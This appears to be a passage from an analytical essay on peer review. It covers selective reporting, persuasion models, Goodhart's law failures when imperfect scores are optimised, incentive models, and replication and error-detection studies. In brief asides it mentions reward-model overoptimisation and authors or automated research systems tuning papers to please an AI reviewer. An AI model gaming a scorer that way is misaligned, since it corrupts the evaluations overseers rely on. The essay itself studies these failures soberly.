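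A reviewer who knew about all 20 tests could correct for them by lowering the threshold for each test from 5% to 0.25%, which would bring the chance of any false positive back to just under 5%. But a reviewer who sees one significant result does not know whether the author ran one test, 20 or 1,000. Assuming the worst worked in the example with four trials because the number of missing trials was known. The number of unreported analyses has no such limit, and a reviewer who always assumed 1,000 would reject the papers of most honest authors who ran only one test.

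Disclosure is still possible in some models where research is secret. *Covert Learning and Disclosure* (Escudé, 2026) considers a sender who learns in secret but has only a limited ability to misreport. In equilibrium, where each side correctly anticipates what the other will do, the receiver is as sceptical as possible and learns everything the sender discovered. The result applies to peer review only if reviewers correctly anticipate how authors search, and the example of the 20 tests suggests that anticipating this is difficult.

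### Choosing a study that will persuade

Even if authors disclose everything, they still choose which studies to run. *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) illustrates this with a prosecutor who wants a conviction whether or not the defendant is guilty. The prosecutor chooses what to investigate but has to report the full outcome. The judge understands this and convicts only if guilt is at least as likely as innocence. Before the investigation, the judge puts the chance of guilt at 30%.

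The same numbers can describe peer review. Suppose that 30 out of every 100 hypotheses are true, and that reviewers accept a paper if its hypothesis is at least 50% likely to be true. With a perfect study, they would accept only the 30 true ones. Authors can get more papers accepted with a study that is always positive when a hypothesis is true and positive three times in seven when it is false. This study gives positive results for all 30 true hypotheses and for 30 of the 70 false ones. Half of the positive results are correct, so reviewers accept all 60 papers.

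| Study | Papers accepted | True hypotheses among them | Correct decisions out of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No study | 0 | 0 | 70 |
| The study that suits authors best | 60 | 30 | 70 |
| A perfect study | 30 | 30 | 100 |
| The study that suits authors best if reviewers require 90% certainty | 33 | 30 | 97 |

The reviewers in this example know exactly how the study works and reason perfectly about the result. But when authors choose the study that suits them best, reviewers make no more correct decisions than if they had rejected every paper unread, because that study gives reviewers just enough confidence to accept.

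Few real authors could adjust a study's error rates so precisely, and reviewers can object to a design that produces too many false positives. The last row of the table shows that a higher standard would remove most of the problem, because authors would have to choose a more informative study to meet it. But reviewers would have to stick to that standard even when they might be tempted to accept a hypothesis that was 60% likely to be true.

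### Researchers who face an approver

Henry and Ottaviani (2019), in *Research and the Approval Process*, study what happens when research takes time and money. In their main example, drug approval, a company gathers evidence step by step and publishes all of it, but benefits from approval even if the drug is harmful. If the company can apply only once, at a time it chooses, it stops researching as soon as the evidence is strong enough for the evaluator to approve. It abandons the drug if the evidence becomes so discouraging that trying to persuade the evaluator is no longer worth the cost.

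If research were free and delay did no harm, this arrangement would never reject a good drug, but it would approve too many bad ones. An evaluator who committed to a standard in advance could avoid both mistakes. This supports the idea that seeking approval can lead to the truth if evaluators set the right standard and keep to it.

Research costs make high standards less attractive. They lead companies to give up on some good drugs too early under every arrangement that Henry and Ottaviani consider. The problem gets worse if the evaluator can keep asking for more evidence, because the company pays for it. An evaluator who can commit to a standard in advance therefore does better with a more lenient one than they would apply if they could keep asking. When research is expensive enough, letting the company decide when to apply can even be best for the company and the evaluator combined. This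 result counts the company's benefit from approval as well as the accuracy of the decision, so it doesn't show that lenient peer review would produce more correct papers. But a reviewer who demands another expensive experiment may cause an author to abandon a true result.

Researchers can also bias a trial while they are running it. *Persuasion Bias in Science* (Di Tillio, Ottaviani and Sørensen, 2017) compares several ways of doing this in a simple model. A treatment may work in Milan, Copenhagen, both or neither. A treated patient's outcome is a score from 0 to 2, with one point if the patient would have been healthy anyway and one point if the treatment works in their city. In the version described here, each of these has a 50% chance of being true. The researcher reports the outcome of one treated patient, and the evaluator uses it to estimate the treatment's average effect across both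 cities.

In an honest trial, the best outcome, 2, occurs a quarter of the time. This result shows that the treatment works in one city, and there is a 50% chance that it works in the other, so the evaluator estimates an average effect of 0.75. Suppose the researcher secretly knows whether the treatment works in one of the cities, and runs the trial there if it does and in the other city if it doesn't. The chance of a 2 rises to three-eighths, but an evaluator who expects this behaviour lowers the estimate to 0.67. If the evaluator requires at least 0.7, no result is good enough, and both sides are worse off than with an honest trial. Di Tillio and colleagues call this a credibility crisis.

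Secretly choosing a healthier patient has a different effect. The chance of a 2 again rises to three-eighths, but a 2 is still possible only if the treatment works in that city, so the estimate stays at 0.75. A demanding evaluator benefits because this choice makes a real effect easier to see. Manipulation therefore does not always harm an evaluator who understands it. But a demanding evaluator is worse off when the researcher runs several experiments and chooses which to report.

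### Conditions for the argument to hold

The argument is most convincing when evidence is hard to fake. The author with four trials could hide a failure but could not turn it into a success. Randomised trials conceal which treatment the next patient will receive, so that doctors cannot send the healthiest patients to one group. This concealment sometimes fails. Di Tillio and colleagues cite evidence that investigators held sealed envelopes up to the light to see the next assignment, and that trials with inadequate concealment reported treatment effects about 40% larger than properly randomised trials.

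Readers also have to be competent and sceptical. *Is No News (Perceived as) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2015) found in laboratory experiments that people were not suspicious enough when others withheld information, so those with the information did not always disclose it. *Persuasion Bias in Science: An Experiment on Strategic Sample Selection* (Degan, Li and Xie, 2019) tested a game based on the model of biased trials. Participants playing researchers manipulated their samples as the theory predicted, but those playing evaluators departed from it significantly, and the researchers always benefited from being able to manipulate. Peer reviewers have more training than these participants, but real researchers can select evidence in many more ways than the game allowed.

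Knowing how an author searched for a result can matter more to readers than whether the author selected the best one. *Strategic Sample Selection* (Di Tillio, Ottaviani and Sørensen, 2021) compares a random measurement with the highest of several. If the measurement errors follow a normal distribution, the highest is more informative to a reader who knows how many measurements were taken. The highest of 20 such errors averages about 1.87 standard deviations above zero but varies only about half as much as a single error. A reader who knows about the 20 measurements can subtract 1.87 standard deviations and get a better estimate than one random measurement would give. A reader who thinks there was only one will overestimate the true value by that amount on average. If the errors follow an exponential distribution, in which very large values are more common, the highest measurement is less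 informative than a random one, even to a reader who knows about the others.

Rivals who gain by exposing errors can partly make up for a reader's ignorance, for example by pointing out a missing trial. Milgrom and Roberts found that when the decision-maker is unsophisticated or poorly informed, competition between interested parties is not generally enough to bring out all the relevant information. If the parties' interests are sufficiently opposed, however, competition can reduce or even remove the decision-maker's need to know the subject or think strategically. Experiments in which AI systems debate each other before a judge rely on a similar idea.

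Di Tillio and colleagues argue that such rivalry helped to produce randomised trials. In a text from 1662, the physician Jan Baptiste van Helmont challenged his opponents to divide 200 or 500 poor patients between them by casting lots. Each side would treat its patients its own way, and they would bet 300 florins on who had fewer funerals. Nobody knows whether the contest took place. Van Helmont may have proposed lots only for fairness, to keep either side from taking the healthier patients. But casting lots also makes it possible to attribute a difference in deaths to the treatments, so a fair way to settle the dispute was also a good way to find out the truth.

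Scientists today often have little to gain from checking each other's work. In *Novelty versus Replicability*, Romero (2017) objects that Kitcher and Strevens rely on strong assumptions about whether findings replicate, and argues that the priority rule systematically discourages replication. A scientist who confirms somebody else's discovery gets little credit. Refuting a famous result may bring more credit, but a scientist has to pay for the replication before knowing how it will turn out.

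## What happens when an imperfect score is optimised

Reviewers rarely check a claim directly, so their scores contain errors. In mathematical models, optimising such a score keeps improving the research under some assumptions, but under others the improvement disappears or the research gets worse. The result depends largely on how often very large errors occur, and on whether people choose among finished papers or write papers to suit the score.

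### Picking the best of 100 papers

Suppose an editor wants the best of 100 papers. For now, quality is a single number that combines correctness and significance, and it is normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1. Each paper's score is its quality plus an error. The errors have the same distribution and are independent of quality, so the reviewers are honest and unbiased but imprecise.

The variances of quality and error add up to 2, so the scores have a standard deviation of √2. The highest of 100 values from a normal distribution is on average about 2.51 standard deviations above the mean. *Calculating the expected range of normal samples* gives a formula for the expected gap between the highest and lowest values, which is twice this distance. The top paper's expected score is therefore √2 × 2.51, or about 3.55. Quality and error have equal variances, so each contributes half of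 this on average, and the paper's expected quality is about 1.77.

Random noise inflates the top score of 3.55 above the paper's expected quality, but selecting by score still helps. A paper picked at random would have an expected quality of 0, and even an editor who could see quality perfectly would get only 2.51. Selection keeps helping as the pool grows. With 10,000 papers, the top score rises to about 5.45 and that paper's expected quality to 2.72.

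*The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) showed that people who choose the option with the highest estimate should expect it to turn out worse than estimated, even if every estimate is unbiased. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin, 2026) looked at 55 papers in *Management Science* on using data to choose a policy. All but two estimated the benefits with a method known to exaggerate them because of this effect.

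The remedy is to discount high scores, which in this example means halving them. Discounting doesn't change the ranking if all the scores are equally noisy, but it can if some are noisier. Suppose careful reviewers, whose errors have a variance of 1, give one paper a 3, and hasty reviewers, whose errors have a variance of 4, give another a 3.5. The first paper's expected quality is 1.5. The second's is only 0.7, because quality accounts for a fifth of the variance in hasty reviewers' scores. The editor should therefore choose the first paper, despite its lower score.

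Real reviewers are probably noisier than those in the example. If reviewers make independent errors, their single-rater reliability equals the share of variance in their scores that comes from quality, which is 0.5 in the example. The National Science Foundation figures that Lee collected range from 0.25 to 0.37. At 0.25, the highest-scoring of 100 papers would have an expected quality of about 1.25. Even that estimate may be too high, because mistakes that reviewers share, such as expecting 48 chromosomes, make them agree more without making them more accurate.

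Scores are also less informative among the selected papers. In the example, the correlation between score and quality is 0.71 across all papers but only about 0.30 among the top 1%. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) proved that when quality and error are both normally distributed, this correlation shrinks towards zero as selection gets stricter. The paper calls the effect benign because the expected quality of the selected papers keeps rising, provided quality varies more than error does. A weak correlation among published papers therefore does not prove that selection failed.

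### When very large errors are common

Fewer than one in three million normally distributed errors fall more than five standard deviations above the average. Heavy-tailed distributions produce such extreme values much more often. Review errors could be heavy-tailed if a contaminated sample or a bug in the code occasionally produces a spectacular false result that every reviewer believes, as seems to have happened with the arsenic paper.

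Suppose half of all papers are good (quality 1) and half are bad (quality 0), and an editor accepts every paper that scores above a cut-off. The table shows the percentage of accepted papers that are good under four assumptions about errors.

| Cut-off | Normal errors | Exponential errors | Power-law errors | Power-law errors, larger for bad papers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 87% | 73% | 89% | 80% |
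| 3 | 94% | 73% | 77% | 53% |
| 5 | 99% | 73% | 66% | 28% |
| 10 | over 99.9% | 73% | 58% | 12% |

The normal errors have a variance of 1. An exponential error exceeds x with probability e^(−x), and a power-law error does so with probability 1/x³ for any x above 1. In the last column, bad papers' errors exceed x with probability 1/x² instead. The same cut-off is stricter in some columns than in others, so only the trend within each column matters.

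If the errors are normally distributed, raising the cut-off keeps increasing the percentage of accepted papers that are good. If they are exponential, raising it eventually stops making a difference. If they follow a power law, the percentage falls back towards 50% as the cut-off rises, which is what accepting papers at random would give.

A good paper needs an error above 9 to score more than 10, while a bad paper needs an error above 10. If errors are normally distributed, an error above 9 is about 15,000 times more likely than one above 10, so nearly every paper that scores more than 10 is good. With power-law errors, it is only 1.37 times more likely, so the extra point a good paper gets for its quality hardly matters, and a very high score mostly reflects a large error in the review.

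Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, proved a general version of this result. Suppose quality V and error X are independent, X is heavy-tailed, and extreme values of V are sufficiently rarer than those of X. Then E[V | X + V ≥ t], the expected quality of everything that scores at least t, approaches the average quality of the whole pool as t increases. They also proved that if very large errors are rare enough and quality has no upper limit, expected quality rises without limit with t.

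Selection can do worse than a random choice if the scores of bad papers contain larger errors, as in the last column. This could happen if authors have more room to exaggerate weak results. At a cut-off of 10, only 12% of accepted papers are good, even though good papers still score higher on average (2.5 against 2). Majka and El-Mhamdi give an example in which the expected quality of the selected items falls to the lowest possible value. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) shows that quality can fall indefinitely when it has no lower limit.

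El-Mhamdi and Hoang also estimate when selection becomes too strict, and mention research papers as one application. If errors follow a power law and quality stays within a fixed range, accepting less than a fraction √(ρ⁻² − 1) of candidates can be counterproductive, where ρ is the correlation between score and quality. By this rough rule, an editor should accept at least the top 14% when the correlation is 0.99. ICLR's acceptance rate of 27.4% would require a correlation of about 0.96, which review scores are very unlikely to reach.

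Selecting on an imperfect score can do damage even with a few hundred candidates. *Whether or Where?* (2026) simulates choosing the top scorer from pools of up to 512. With normally distributed errors, larger pools always gave better results. With the heaviest-tailed errors, quality eventually fell at every level of correlation tested, although a higher correlation delayed and softened the fall. In one of the failing cases, the score still ranked 83% of pairs correctly. A reviewer who usually picks the better of two papers may therefore still be poor at picking the best of several hundred.

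These results depend on whether review errors are heavy-tailed, which is uncertain. Kwa and colleagues examined two AI models that score text and found that the scores mostly looked light-tailed, which suggests that the errors are too. But those models rated short texts, and a paper can be badly wrong in many more ways. Heavy tails also vary in severity. According to *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026), picking the best of a limited number of candidates avoids the worst failures when scores have moderately heavy tails. Training a model on such scores lacks this protection.

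A scoring scale with a maximum also limits the damage. If reviewers in the example could not give more than a 3, the editor could not set a higher cut-off, and the percentage of good papers with power-law errors would never fall below 77%. But the editor could not distinguish among the papers with top marks. NeurIPS's scale, which stops at 6, has the same trade-off.

Significance may be less vulnerable than correctness when an imperfect score is optimised. Correctness has an upper limit, but a few discoveries matter far more than the rest, so significance may be heavy-tailed. El-Mhamdi and Hoang found that if extreme quality is more common than extreme error, the score becomes a better guide to quality at the highest scores.

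### Four ways for a score to fail

The discussion so far has covered only selection from a fixed set of papers. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four ways that optimising a measure can weaken its connection to the goal. Two of them, regressional and extremal failure, can occur through selection alone. Causal and adversarial failures occur when someone acts on the system, as researchers do when they produce work to win approval.

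The example of the best of 100 papers illustrates regressional Goodhart. Selecting for a high score also selects for favourable error, so the winner is worse than its score suggests. Manheim and Garrabrant think this effect is unavoidable with any inexact measure. *Embedded Agency* (2019) points out that it is also the easiest failure to correct, because a reader who knows how noisy the scores are can discount them.

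Extremal Goodhart occurs when optimisation reaches cases unlike those in which people observed the link between the measure and the goal. Manheim and Garrabrant compare it to using a wind gauge in winds stronger than it was built for. In peer review, difficult mathematics may be a sign of careful work as long as reviewers can follow it. Past that point they can't tell a deep argument from a confused one, and an author who keeps adding difficulty may get credit for either. Discounting doesn't solve this problem, because experience with ordinary papers doesn't reliably show how large the discount should be.

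Causal Goodhart occurs when people using a measure change something and so break the link between the measure and what it is meant to track. For example, a conference might notice that its best papers tend to discuss their limitations at length, and require every paper to do so. Careful researchers wrote these discussions because they had thought about their work's weaknesses, but now careless researchers write them too. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives a similar example, in which informative answers may tend to be long, but lengthening an answer does not make it more informative.

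Manheim and Garrabrant describe several versions of this failure. Someone can alter the measure directly, as when an editor raises a paper's score without changing the paper, or change something that affects both the measure and the goal. For example, if a university teaches all its scientists to write well, their papers may become both clearer and better, but clear writing will then be a weaker sign of which scientists are careful. Causal failure does not always make the work worse, but it can make further optimisation less useful.

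Adversarial Goodhart involves people whose goals differ from those of whoever uses the measure. A conference wants good papers, while an author may just want an acceptance. Some authors tune their text to get a favourable assessment from a language model that helps reviewers. Others run 20 analyses and submit the best one. The conference then selects from papers whose authors have already selected for favourable error, so the highest scores contain even more of it.

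The "cobra effect" is named after a story, possibly untrue, in which officials in colonial India offered a reward for dead cobras and people bred cobras to collect it. A journal that favoured papers with a replication could create a similar problem, because authors might repeat an easy part of the study that nobody doubted.

Several of these failures can occur together. An automated research system might produce a thousand drafts (adding favourable error), some of them unlike any paper its reviewer has seen (an extremal failure), while its operator adjusts the writing to suit that reviewer (an adversarial failure).

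Authors' efforts to please reviewers can also make a signal more informative. *Certification under Cheap Generation* (2026) models journals that receive both genuine papers and machine-made ones that take little effort to produce. If reviewers reward good presentation, genuine authors put more effort into it. Their papers can then become more polished than the machine-made ones, which makes polish a sign of a genuine paper. This depends on what everyone expects. In one numerical example, the weight that reviewers should give to presentation goes from positive to negative as the mix of submissions changes, and then jumps to strongly positive. When the weight is negative, reviewers should count polish against a paper, and genuine authors respond by polishing less.

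### Work that reviewers cannot see

Even an error-free score can be harmful if it measures only part of the job. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) begins with a dispute about paying teachers according to their students' test results. Supporters expect teachers to work harder, while opponents expect them to drop whatever the tests don't measure, such as encouraging curiosity and creative thinking.

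Holmstrom and Milgrom show that the opponents can be right, using the example of a builder renovating a house. The owner can measure whether the builder finishes on time, but not the builder's attention to detail. The model makes three important assumptions:

- An hour of either kind of work is equally tiring.
- Without any attention to detail, the job is worth nothing to the owner.
- The builder is willing to do a certain amount of work without a bonus.

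If the owner pays even a small bonus for finishing on time, an hour spent on speed earns more than an equally tiring hour spent on detail, so the builder spends every hour on speed and the job is worthless. The owner therefore does best to pay a fixed wage with no bonus, because the builder then has no financial reason to prefer either task and will divide the time as the owner asks.

In research, reviewers can see the number of experiments and the quality of the figures, but they can't easily see whether an author reran an analysis that had already given the desired answer, or spent a week looking for a flaw in the data. A university that promotes people for publishing is like the owner who pays for speed, while a permanent post with a fixed salary is closer to the wage without a bonus. *Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery?* (2026) applies the same reasoning in a model where authors pursue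 acceptance and neglect difficult verification, and reviewers also adapt.

The result is less severe if the two kinds of work compete less directly. Suppose both are equally valuable and the measurable one can be measured exactly. Let c be how much harder an hour on one task makes the next hour on the other, relative to how much harder it makes another hour on the same task. Holmstrom and Milgrom's formula then implies that the best bonus is (1 − c) times the value of the measured work. The bonus should therefore be zero if the tasks compete fully (c = 1) and equal the work's full value if they do not affect each other (c = 0).

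If one task makes the other easier, c is negative and the bonus should be higher still. Writing a detailed methods section could have this effect, because authors who have to explain every step may notice a mistake. Redrawing figures until the deadline is more likely to take time away from checking. Seeking approval can therefore improve the hidden work or displace it, depending on what reviewers reward.

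Holmstrom and Milgrom also suggest giving measurable and unmeasurable tasks to different people. A laboratory could reward one scientist for producing papers and pay another a fixed salary to look for errors in them.

### When reviewers check only some of the work

You, Cao and Gurevych (2026), in *Preventing the Collapse of Peer Review Requires Verification-First AI*, combine noisy scores and authors' incentives in one model. Reviewers have limited time for direct checks. If the submissions would take five times as many hours to check as reviewers have available, the share of checking, q, is 0.2. A direct check reveals a paper's true quality, T. Without one, reviewers see T + Δ, where Δ is an error that averages zero and is independent of quality. You and colleagues write the score as

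S = qT + (1 − q)(T + Δ) = T + (1 − q)Δ.

The correlation between score and quality follows in three steps:

1. The error is unrelated to quality, so the covariance of S and T is simply Var(T).
2. The variance of the score is Var(T) + (1 − q)²Var(Δ).
3. A correlation is the covariance divided by both standard deviations. If r is the ratio of error variance to quality variance, Var(Δ)/Var(T), this gives (1 + (1 − q)²r)^(−1/2).

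For q = 0.2 and r = 4, the correlation between score and quality is 0.53. It would be 0.45 if reviewers checked nothing and 1 if they checked everything. If quality and error are both normally distributed, a correlation of 0.53 means that quality accounts for, on average, only 28% of the amount by which a high score exceeds the mean. The highest-scoring of 100 papers would have an expected quality about 1.33 standard deviations above the mean.

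The formula does not quite match the accompanying description, in which reviewers check a paper with probability q and otherwise judge it by appearances. The formula instead averages both kinds of judgement within each paper, as if reviewers checked a fifth of every paper. If each paper gets one or the other, the variance from errors is (1 − q)Var(Δ), so (1 − q)² in the formula becomes 1 − q, and the correlation is 0.49 instead of 0.53.

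That difference is small, but it grows with more checking. To reach a correlation of 0.8 with r = 4, reviewers would need a q of about 0.63 under the published formula, and 0.86 if each paper is either fully checked or not checked at all. The published formula therefore overstates how well partial checking would work at a conference that fully checks only some papers. Such a conference could do better by recording which papers it had checked and discounting the scores of the rest. With q = 0.2 and r = 4, this would raise the correlation from 0.49 to 0.60.

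You and colleagues then consider how authors respond. An author divides one unit of effort between improving the research, which gets a share e, and improving its appearance, which gets 1 − e. The author's payoff is

f(e) + (1 − q)γ(1 − e),

where f(e) is the reward for real improvements and γ is how much effort spent on appearance raises the score when reviewers do not check. The author should keep moving effort towards the research until another unit would earn the same either way, which happens when f′(e) = (1 − q)γ.

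Suppose f(e) = 2e − e², so f′(e) = 2 − 2e, and q is again 0.2. If γ is 1.5, the condition is 2 − 2e = 1.2, and the author devotes 0.4 of their effort to research. If γ rises to 2.5, perhaps because a language model makes it easier to write an impressive paper, the condition becomes 2 − 2e = 2, and the author devotes none to research. At the higher γ, reviewers would have to raise q to 0.52 to bring research effort back to 0.4.

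The ratio r does not appear in this condition, so a field's scores can be accurate even when its authors have no reason to do good research. If every author put the same effort into appearance, all the scores would rise together and could still rank the papers correctly, but every paper would be worse than it might have been. You and colleagues conclude that a prestigious venue's past record offers it no protection.

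The complete collapse depends on strong assumptions, one of which is that the first bit of real research earns only a limited reward. If f(e) is √e instead, the first bit is extremely valuable, and with γ = 2.5 the author still devotes about 6% of the effort to the research.

A more important assumption is that improving a paper's appearance never becomes less rewarding. The tenth revision of an introduction probably helps less than the first. If the returns to appearance diminish in the same way as the returns to research in the first example, then with γ = 2.5 the author would devote a third of the effort to research.

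The model also assumes that effort on appearance does nothing for the research, that authors do not care about being right for its own sake, and that they lose nothing if someone later exposes a mistake. Relaxing any of these assumptions would make a collapse less likely.

You et al. call the collapse mathematically inevitable if claims multiply and become easier to fake while reviewers' capacity to check them stays the same. Their equations do not show that more claims alone would cause it. With γ = 1.5, an author would still devote a quarter of their effort to research even if reviewers checked nothing. A collapse requires γ to be at least f′(0), the reward for the first bit of real work, and whether AI tools will raise it that far is an empirical question.

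The paper recommends that AI tools help reviewers verify claims instead of imitating human reviews. You and Cao are affiliated with CSPaper, a paper-review product, so they may have a commercial interest in how conferences use such tools. That is a reason to treat the recommendation with caution, though anyone can check the paper's algebra.

Models differ on whether careless reviewing encourages polish. You and colleagues assume that appearance matters most when reviewers don't check. In *Buying the Right to Monitor* (2026), polish influences only the reviewers who make an effort, because the others don't read closely enough to notice it, so authors polish their papers less when more reviewers shirk. The more realistic assumption probably depends on the kind of polish, since a hurried reader may notice a striking abstract but not a carefully worded proof.

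But less polish does not necessarily mean better research. *Hidden Actions and Hidden Information in Peer Review* (2025) models authors who can raise their chance of producing a good paper by working harder, but who make no effort if the journal always accepts bad papers.

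## Can reviewers tell correct results from incorrect ones?

The models of optimisation depend on how accurately reviewers judge a paper. Researchers have measured this by planting errors in manuscripts and counting how many reviewers find. Others have repeated published studies to see how often approved results replicate, and have asked experts to predict the outcomes beforehand.

### Errors planted in manuscripts

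In the 1990s Fiona Godlee, Catharine Gale and Christopher Martyn took a paper that a weekly medical journal had accepted, added eight weaknesses with the authors' permission, and sent it to 420 of the journal's reviewers. According to the *1997 Abstracts* of the Peer Review Congress, a conference on research into journals, 221 reviewers sent back a report. They commented on a median of two weaknesses, and nobody mentioned more than five. The experiment was meant to test whether reviews improve when reviewers don't know the authors' names or have to sign their reports, but neither made a significant difference.

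A larger experiment at the *BMJ*, a general medical journal, had similar results. In *What errors do peer reviewers detect?*, Schroter, Black and colleagues (2008) sent 607 reviewers three papers, each containing nine major and five minor errors of method. Reviewers found an average of 2.58 major errors in the first paper, 2.71 in the second and 3.0 in the third. They most often noticed biased randomisation, a flaw in how a trial assigns patients to treatments. Over 60% of the reviewers who rejected a paper pointed it out, compared with less than 40% of those who did not. Reviewers' verdicts were therefore somewhat related to the errors, although reviewers who already disliked a paper may have looked harder for faults.

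A reviewer doesn't have to find all nine errors to reject a paper, so these figures could make peer review look worse than it is. But a real paper may have only one serious flaw. The average reviewer of the first paper had about a 29% chance of noticing any given major error. If three reviewers each had that chance independently, at least one would notice the flaw about 64% of the time (1 − 0.71³). The real figure is probably lower, since reviewers tend to spot the same obvious errors and miss the same subtle ones.

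Training helped only a little. Schroter and colleagues gave some reviewers a face-to-face course and others a package to study by themselves. *What are the benefits of training peer reviewers?*, an evidence review by the medical research organisation Cochrane, found only one trial of whether training helps reviewers detect errors. Trained reviewers found an average of 3.25 of nine errors and untrained reviewers 2.7, and Cochrane rates the certainty of this evidence as low. ASAPbio, a non-profit that promotes changes in scientific publishing, reports that the *BMJ* reviewers' improvement was no longer apparent six months later. Training also made them more likely to recommend rejection. This doesn't show that they judged papers better, because every test paper was flawed and nobody measured whether they would also reject more sound papers.

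Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, ran a similar test on automated reviewers, planting 100 errors in ten psychology papers and giving the papers to leading AI models and two commercial review tools. The best system found 71 errors and the worst found 30. Together, the systems found 93, and the seven they missed were all cases where Litvak had deleted information instead of inserting a mistake. Reviewers of any kind may find it harder to notice missing information, such as an unfavourable result.

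Litvak did not measure false alarms, which matter because a reviewer who objected to every sentence would find every error. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) accounts for false alarms. It tests AI reviewers on 177 errors planted in astrophysics papers and 180 in machine learning papers, and also gives them a clean copy of each paper, so that any errors they report there can be counted against them.

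Planted errors may also differ from the mistakes authors actually make. *To Err Is Human* (2025) used a language model to look for real mistakes in published AI papers. Human experts checked 316 of the possible mistakes it reported and confirmed 83.2% of them. The confirmed mistakes had all remained in the papers after peer review. This figure does not measure how many mistakes reviewers had already caught, or how many of the remaining ones affected a paper's conclusions.

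### How often approved findings replicate

Whether a paper has visible mistakes doesn't settle whether its conclusion is true. Replication tests the conclusion more directly. The largest recent replication effort, SCORE (Systematizing Confidence in Open Research and Evidence), covers the social and behavioural sciences and was funded by DARPA, the US defence research agency.

*Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences* (Tyner, Abatayo and colleagues, 2026) reports attempts to replicate 274 claims from 164 papers published in 54 journals between 2009 and 2018. Each team wrote down its methods in advance, and other researchers reviewed them, including an author of the original study if one agreed. By the most common measure of success, a statistically significant result with the same pattern as the original, 151 claims (55.1%) replicated. Some papers contributed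 several claims, and if each paper counts equally, the rate is 49.3%. For about 10% of papers, the replication found a significant result with the opposite pattern.

The effects also shrank. Tyner and colleagues expressed most of them as a correlation, which is 0 if two things are unrelated and 1 if they are perfectly related. The median was 0.25 in the original studies and 0.10 in the replications. Squaring a correlation gives the share of variation that the two things have in common, so that share fell from about 6% to 1%. Replication rates ranged from 42.5% in economics to 63.1% in education, but differences of this size could easily be due to chance.

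A failed replication does not prove that the original claim was false, because a study can miss a real effect by chance. The replication teams tried to prevent this by using large samples. If the effects were as large as the original studies reported, the typical replication had a 99.6% chance of detecting them. But if the true correlation were 0.10 and each study measured it in a random sample, a replication with 545 participants, the median in SCORE, would find a significant result only about 65% of the time.

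The original studies had a median of 206 participants. At that size, a correlation must be at least 0.14 to be statistically significant. If the true correlation were 0.10, every significant positive result would therefore exaggerate it, even if the researchers did nothing wrong. The same effect makes the top-scoring of 100 papers worse than its score suggests.

A replication can also fail because the researchers make mistakes, or because it differs from the original in a way nobody thought important. Tyner and colleagues cite a 2009 study of political behaviour that used President Obama as a stimulus. Researchers repeating it today could use Obama again, the current president, or the leader of the participants' own country, and the right choice depends on why Obama mattered to the original claim. Even a successful replication does not prove the original result correct, because both studies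 may share a design flaw that produces the same misleading result.

These uncertainties make it hard to say which individual claims are false, but published effects in these fields still seem to be too large in general. If the original estimates had been imprecise but unbiased, about half of the replications should have found a larger effect than the original, whereas only about a fifth did.

### Thirteen measures of success

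Tyner and colleagues also applied 12 other measures of success. Across all 13, the replication rate ranged from 28.6% to 74.8%, with a median of 49.3%. The rates vary so much because the measures define success differently. For example, suppose an original study of 206 people finds a correlation of 0.25, and a replication with 545 people finds 0.10. The table applies three of the measures to this pair.

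| Measure | Result for this pair | Papers that passed in SCORE |
|---|---|---|
| Do the two studies combined show an effect? | Yes: the combined correlation is 0.14, clearly above zero | 74.8% |
| Is the replication significant, with the same pattern? | Yes: p is about 0.02 | 49.3% |
| Is the original estimate within the replication's 95% confidence interval? | No: the interval is 0.02 to 0.18 | 28.6% |

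The most lenient measure counts the original study as part of the evidence, which makes sense only if nobody selected that study for its favourable result. The strictest measure tests whether the original study got the size of the effect right, so a replication that finds a much larger effect also fails. A doctor deciding whether a treatment is worth its side effects needs to know the size of the effect, while a psychologist testing a theory may only need to know that there is one. Reviewers who approved the original paper could therefore have been right that an effect exists but wrong about its size.

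### Predicting which findings will fail

SCORE also tested whether people could predict the replications. *Large-scale human predictions of the replicability of published social and behavioural science* (Mody and colleagues, 2026) compares two forecasting methods applied to 3,000 papers. A project called Replication Markets let people trade bets on whether a finding would replicate, and treated the market price as a probability. In another project, repliCATS, participants worked in groups. They read a paper and privately estimated the chance that its claim would replicate, then saw each other's estimates and reasons, discussed them, and made a second private estimate. The organisers combined the second estimates into a group forecast.

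Both methods had a median area under the curve (AUC) of 0.76. The AUC is the chance that, in a random pair of one finding that replicated and one that did not, the forecasters gave the higher probability to the one that replicated. Guessing would give 0.5 and perfect forecasts would give 1, so these forecasters ranked about three in four such pairs correctly.

However, Mody and colleagues could check the forecasts against only 37 replications. If about half of those succeeded, a standard approximation gives the AUC of 0.76 a margin of error of about 0.16, so the true value could plausibly be anywhere from 0.60 to 0.92. Abatayo and colleagues' *Assessments of Credibility in the Social and Behavioral Sciences* reports less encouraging results from the same programme. It compared replication outcomes with human and machine predictions and found a median correlation of only 0.23, with a range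 from −0.10 to 0.47. An AUC of 0.76 corresponds to a correlation of about 0.45 under simple assumptions, near the top of that range. The machine predictions may account for some of the weaker correlations, since the Center for Open Science's *Large-Scale Collaboration Releases New Findings on Research Credibility* (2026) reports that none of SCORE's three automated methods was consistently effective.

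In *Using prediction markets and forecasting surveys to predict 28 replication outcomes*, Chandrashekar, Viganola and colleagues (2026) ran markets on whether 28 classic findings in social psychology and decision making would replicate. Participants got $50 to trade with and could read the original articles and the replication plans. On average, 40 to 48 people traded on each finding. The markets predicted that 70% of the findings would replicate, but only 16 (57%) did.

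If a price above 50% counts as a prediction of success, the markets predicted 18 of the 28 outcomes correctly. Predicting success every time would have been correct for 16. The prices were more informative than this comparison suggests, because their correlation with the outcomes was 0.43, although the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.07 to 0.69. The correlation was 0.08 in the first round of markets and 0.56 in the second, but with so few studies the difference could be due to chance.

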